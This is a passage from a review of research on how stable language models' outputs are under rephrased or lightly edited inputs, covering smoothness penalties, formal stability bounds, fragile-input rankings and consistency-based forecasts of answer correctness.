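Model B is the most stable, but only model A is always right. Models A and C are equally sensitive, although C is wrong about both edited questions. The number of words changed does not distinguish the two edits, because each replaces a single word. A useful measure must include only changes that should preserve the answer.

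Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a language model to rephrase each question and kept a new version only if it passed two automatic checks. In one, a language model judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information. In the other, a model trained for natural language inference checked whether each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the result for 92–98% of the pairs they examined, so a few of the accepted pairs may still differ in meaning, and a model may be right to answer those differently.

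### Language models used as classifiers

A language model with a small extra layer on top can choose from a list of labels, and smoothness then means much the same as it does for image classifiers. The main difference is that a word cannot change by a tiny amount, as a pixel can, so the output has no slope with respect to the text. *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2025) therefore measures slopes with respect to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model.

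Their method, JACHESS, penalises the size of each layer's Jacobian J and the size of its Hessian, which describes how quickly the slopes in J change. Calculating every entry would take too much computation, so they estimate the sizes using random vectors v with independent, normally distributed components. The average of ‖vᵀJ‖² over such vectors equals the sum of the squared entries of J, and a few vectors give a usable estimate. The calculation needs no labels, so they can also apply the penalties to unlabelled text.

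They tested five models, the largest being the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Seven of the tasks are classification. In the eighth, models rate how similar two sentences are. The penalty raised the score on that task for four of the five models and lowered it slightly for the other.

They also trained models on one dataset and tested them on another for the same task. The table gives Llama 2's scores out of 100, first with ordinary training and then with JACHESS. The tasks are judging film reviews (SST-2), inference between texts (QNLI and RTE), and recognising paraphrases (QQP and MRPC).

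| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.7 → 97.3 | 89.2 → 91.5 |
| QNLI | 92.5 → 94.0 | 76.8 → 79.6 |
| RTE | 78.1 → 81.3 | 83.2 → 85.2 |
| QQP | 91.0 → 92.9 | 74.1 → 78.7 |
| MRPC | 91.2 → 95.1 | 79.0 → 86.1 |

On four of the five test sets, the penalty helped more when the training data came from a different dataset. This is encouraging, although the lower scores in that setting also left more room for improvement.

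Penalising only the slopes of the output scores is simpler and tests smoothness in the literal sense more directly. This penalty lowered Llama 2's average on the eight original tasks from 86.8 to 86.3, but raised its score in all six tests on a different dataset, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Smoother outputs therefore seem to have helped only on new sources.

The effect also depends on which layers are smoothed, as well as on the amount of smoothing. When Jukić and Šnajder applied the strongest JACHESS penalties to the layers that were already smoothest, Llama 2's average rose to 89.5. When they applied the strongest penalties to the least smooth layers, it fell to 81.9, and all five models did worse than with ordinary training. Applying the Hessian penalty to 50 dimensions of each layer instead of 10 also lowered the average, from 89.5 to 88.0, a drop they attribute to excessive smoothing.

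In these experiments, Jukić and Šnajder enforced smoothness during training but did not use it to rank finished models or predict their errors. They tested robustness by adding random noise to the embeddings and by replacing up to 20% of the tokens with a marker for unknown words. JACHESS reduced the damage, but neither test involved a deliberate attack.

Jukić's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, describes a method that comes closer to a forecast. It uses the smoothness of a model's layers to decide when to stop training, a decision that normally depends on accuracy on labelled validation data. The tasks were again classification, such as sorting questions by type and news by topic. The method compares a network with earlier versions of itself, which is easier than comparing networks with different designs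 and training data.

### Smoother training beyond classification

In *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025) also train networks to be smoother, and two of their tasks go beyond classification. Their method, DIPNet, adds Gaussian noise to the input of every layer and learns how much noise to add. The noise stays on after training, and the prediction is an average over several runs. Averaging over nearby inputs flattens sharp changes in a function. They prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable noise distribution lowers the maximum slope of a single layer, but they don't prove that training finds such a distribution.

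One of these tasks is to write out solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for three small language models after different kinds of training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.45 | 32.68 | 42.00 |
| Search for flat minima | 74.22 | 31.84 | 39.65 |
| Noise at the input only | 75.59 | 33.06 | 41.24 |
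| DIPNet | 75.66 | 35.56 | 42.08 |

Of the 1,319 test problems, Qwen solved about 16 more with DIPNet than with ordinary training, Llama 38 more and Gemma one more. For Qwen, adding noise only at the input worked almost as well. Searching for flat minima, which aims at smoothness in the weights rather than the input, lowered accuracy in all three models. The test problems come from the same source as the training data, so the results provide no evidence about performance on problems from new sources.

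The other task does involve a new source. Hao and colleagues trained small networks to predict air temperature from weather data and tested them under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. DIPNet reduced the average squared error in both cases, and by more under unfamiliar conditions. This suggests that smoother training can also help with predicting numbers, although Hao and colleagues compared DIPNet only with ordinary training on this task.

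They also report better results under "adversarial attacks" on image classifiers, but they use the term unusually. They altered the training images and measured accuracy on unaltered test images, which shows how well a network learns from damaged data rather than how well it resists an attack. In all these experiments, they enforced smoothness and did not use it to predict anything.

### Defining stability for generated text

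Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives a formal definition of stability for models that write text. It takes a prompt x, a slightly edited prompt x′ and a reference reply, normally the model's own reply to x. At each position in the reference reply, the model calculates probabilities for the next token twice, once after each prompt, with the earlier words of the reply held fixed. D(x, x′) is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between these pairs of distributions. The stability of the model is then

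R = 1 − average over x of [ max D(x, x′) ]

where the maximum covers every x′ within ε edits of x. Fixing the reply matters because otherwise two replies that diverge early would be hard to compare token by token.

Local sensitivity is the largest value of D that the smallest possible edit can produce, and it corresponds to a local Lipschitz constant. Maloyan shows that if D never exceeds L times the number of edits, then

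R ≥ 1 − L · ε

For example, if L = 0.05 with up to two edits, stability is at least 0.90. But high stability limits sensitivity only on average. If R = 0.90, the largest divergence averages 0.10 over prompts, so it can exceed 0.5 for at most 20% of them, though the model could still be extremely sensitive on those prompts.

Connecting stability to errors is harder. For a model that chooses its verdict from a fixed list, Maloyan proves that the share of inputs on which an attacker limited to ε edits can cause a bad verdict is no larger than the share whose verdict changes under some permitted edit. The proof assumes that the model gives no bad verdicts on unedited inputs. If 90% of inputs keep their verdict under every permitted edit, the attacker can succeed on at most 10%. Checking every edit is difficult because a 50-token prompt and a 100,000-token vocabulary allow about five million single-token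 replacements, and testing only some of them can make a model look safer than it is.

No such bound exists for generated text, and Maloyan describes finding one as an open problem. The average divergence along one reference reply can be small even when there is a large change at the token that matters, such as between "17" and "7".

A small experiment with GPT-4o-mini illustrates how hard stability is to measure. Maloyan made five harmless edits to each of 20 prompts, such as inserting a word or changing the punctuation. Only 5% of the edited prompts produced exactly the same reply as the original. Estimated stability averaged 0.115 and ranged from 0.005 to 0.540 across prompts.

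These figures probably exaggerate the model's instability because the model wrote each reply freely, whereas the definition holds the reference reply fixed. Maloyan acknowledges this departure. If one reply begins "Paris is" and the other "The capital is", comparing their probabilities position by position gives large divergences even if both name the same city. The experiment also didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it did not test whether stability predicts correctness.

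### Ranking inputs instead of models

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, ask which inputs a given model handles least stably. They represent each text by one vector from the model's first layer and one from its last, and link similar texts in a graph. For two neighbouring texts, γ is the distance between them at the last layer divided by the distance at the first. A text's score is the average over its neighbours of

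γ³ + γ⁻³

The smallest possible value is 2, when γ = 1. Doubling or halving a distance gives 8.125, so a text counts as fragile whether the model moves its neighbours further away or closer. A network that gave every text the same output would have an infinite score, so the measure doesn't reward a constant classifier. But it measures more than smoothness, and it may penalise useful behaviour, because a good sentiment classifier should bring favourable reviews closer together.

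Cheng and colleagues made small edits to the 1% of texts with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest, and compared the model's internal representation before and after. For GPT-2 on film reviews, the similarity was 0.9990 for low-scoring texts and 0.9153 for high-scoring ones, where 1 means no change of direction. The difference was much smaller for Llama 2 on an inference dataset (0.9925 for low-scoring texts and 0.9842 for high-scoring ones).

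They also compared their score with a ranking based on the Jacobian, using more elaborate edits such as synonym replacement. For GPT-2, the Jacobian ranking separated stable and unstable texts by only 0.0001 on film reviews and 0.0149 on the inference dataset, while the new score separated them by 0.0209 and 0.0265. The Jacobian, which measures the slope at a single point, was therefore a poor guide to the effect of changing a whole word. These tests predict how far the model's internal activity will shift, but a shift does not necessarily lead to an error.

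Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts vulnerability. Existing attacks on language models' safeguards succeeded more often on the highest-scoring 1% of prompts than on a random 1%. However, the dataset has 520 prompts, so each group contained only about five. They also compared different prompts to the same model, so the result doesn't show whether a smoother model is harder to attack.

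The score also helped in training, though this result is again about classification. Giving high-scoring texts more weight raised a classifier's accuracy on adversarial versions of three GLUE tasks by 3.55 to 5.26 points, without lowering its accuracy on the original versions.

### Forecasting whether an answer is right

Average accuracy can hide how much a model's results change when questions are rephrased. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on rephrased factual and mathematical questions, and removed random variation by having each model always choose its most probable token. Rephrasing usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, because the questions a model newly got right offset those it newly got wrong. Yet for some models and datasets, up to 23% of questions changed between correct and incorrect, and up to 47% had conflicting results across wordings.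 The study did not test whether this instability predicts errors on new data.

Variation in accuracy is also a poor measure of sensitivity, because it cannot distinguish a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer to each wording (*Flip-Flop Consistency*, 2025). The POSIX index addresses this by comparing how probable the same reply is under different versions of a prompt.

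*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) gives a model several versions of a problem that differ only in ways that should not matter. It defines sensitivity as the largest fall in the log probability of the correct answer relative to a base version. A problem counts as sensitive if this fall reaches 0.5, which is roughly a drop in probability from 0.80 to 0.49. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 in every version has a sensitivity of zero, so here too a model can have low sensitivity and be consistently wrong. The measure also requires the correct answer, so it cannot be used to forecast performance from unlabelled data. The study uses sensitivity as the outcome it tries to predict from the model's hidden layers, not as a predictor.

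Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, test a forecast more directly. They add a sentence before a question that shares its topic but is irrelevant to its answer. For example, they put a remark about tourists at a castle before a question about visitor numbers at Buckingham Palace. They collect 30 replies to the original question and 30 to versions with added sentences, then measure the distance between the two sets. A smaller distance gives a higher score, which they call cross-contextual consistency.

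The table shows how well this score and two alternatives identify correct answers, averaged over 16 models. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Same question" measures agreement among repeated replies to an unchanged prompt.

| Task | Rephrased question | Same question | Added context |
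|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Long factual texts (FActScore) | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 0.778 | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| Short factual answers (SimpleQA) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.547 | 0.577 | 0.597 |

Adding context gives the best forecast on every task, including free-form answers and computer code. But repeating the question unchanged gives most of the benefit, and this measures the model's uncertainty rather than its smoothness. Adding context improves on repetition by 0.015 to 0.079. Rephrasing the question, which is closer to what neighborhood invariance does with images, works slightly worse than repeating it on all six tasks. Wu and colleagues point out that rephrasing can change a question's meaning, which may explain part of the gap.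 On the statistics questions, none of the three methods is much better than guessing.

These forecasts are about which of a model's answers are correct, whereas the image studies mostly predicted which of several models would do best on data from a new source. Wu and colleagues plot the consistency of 26 models on the statistics questions against their release dates, and find that newer models tend to be more consistent. Newer models also differ from older ones in size, training data and training methods, any of which could improve both consistency and accuracy.
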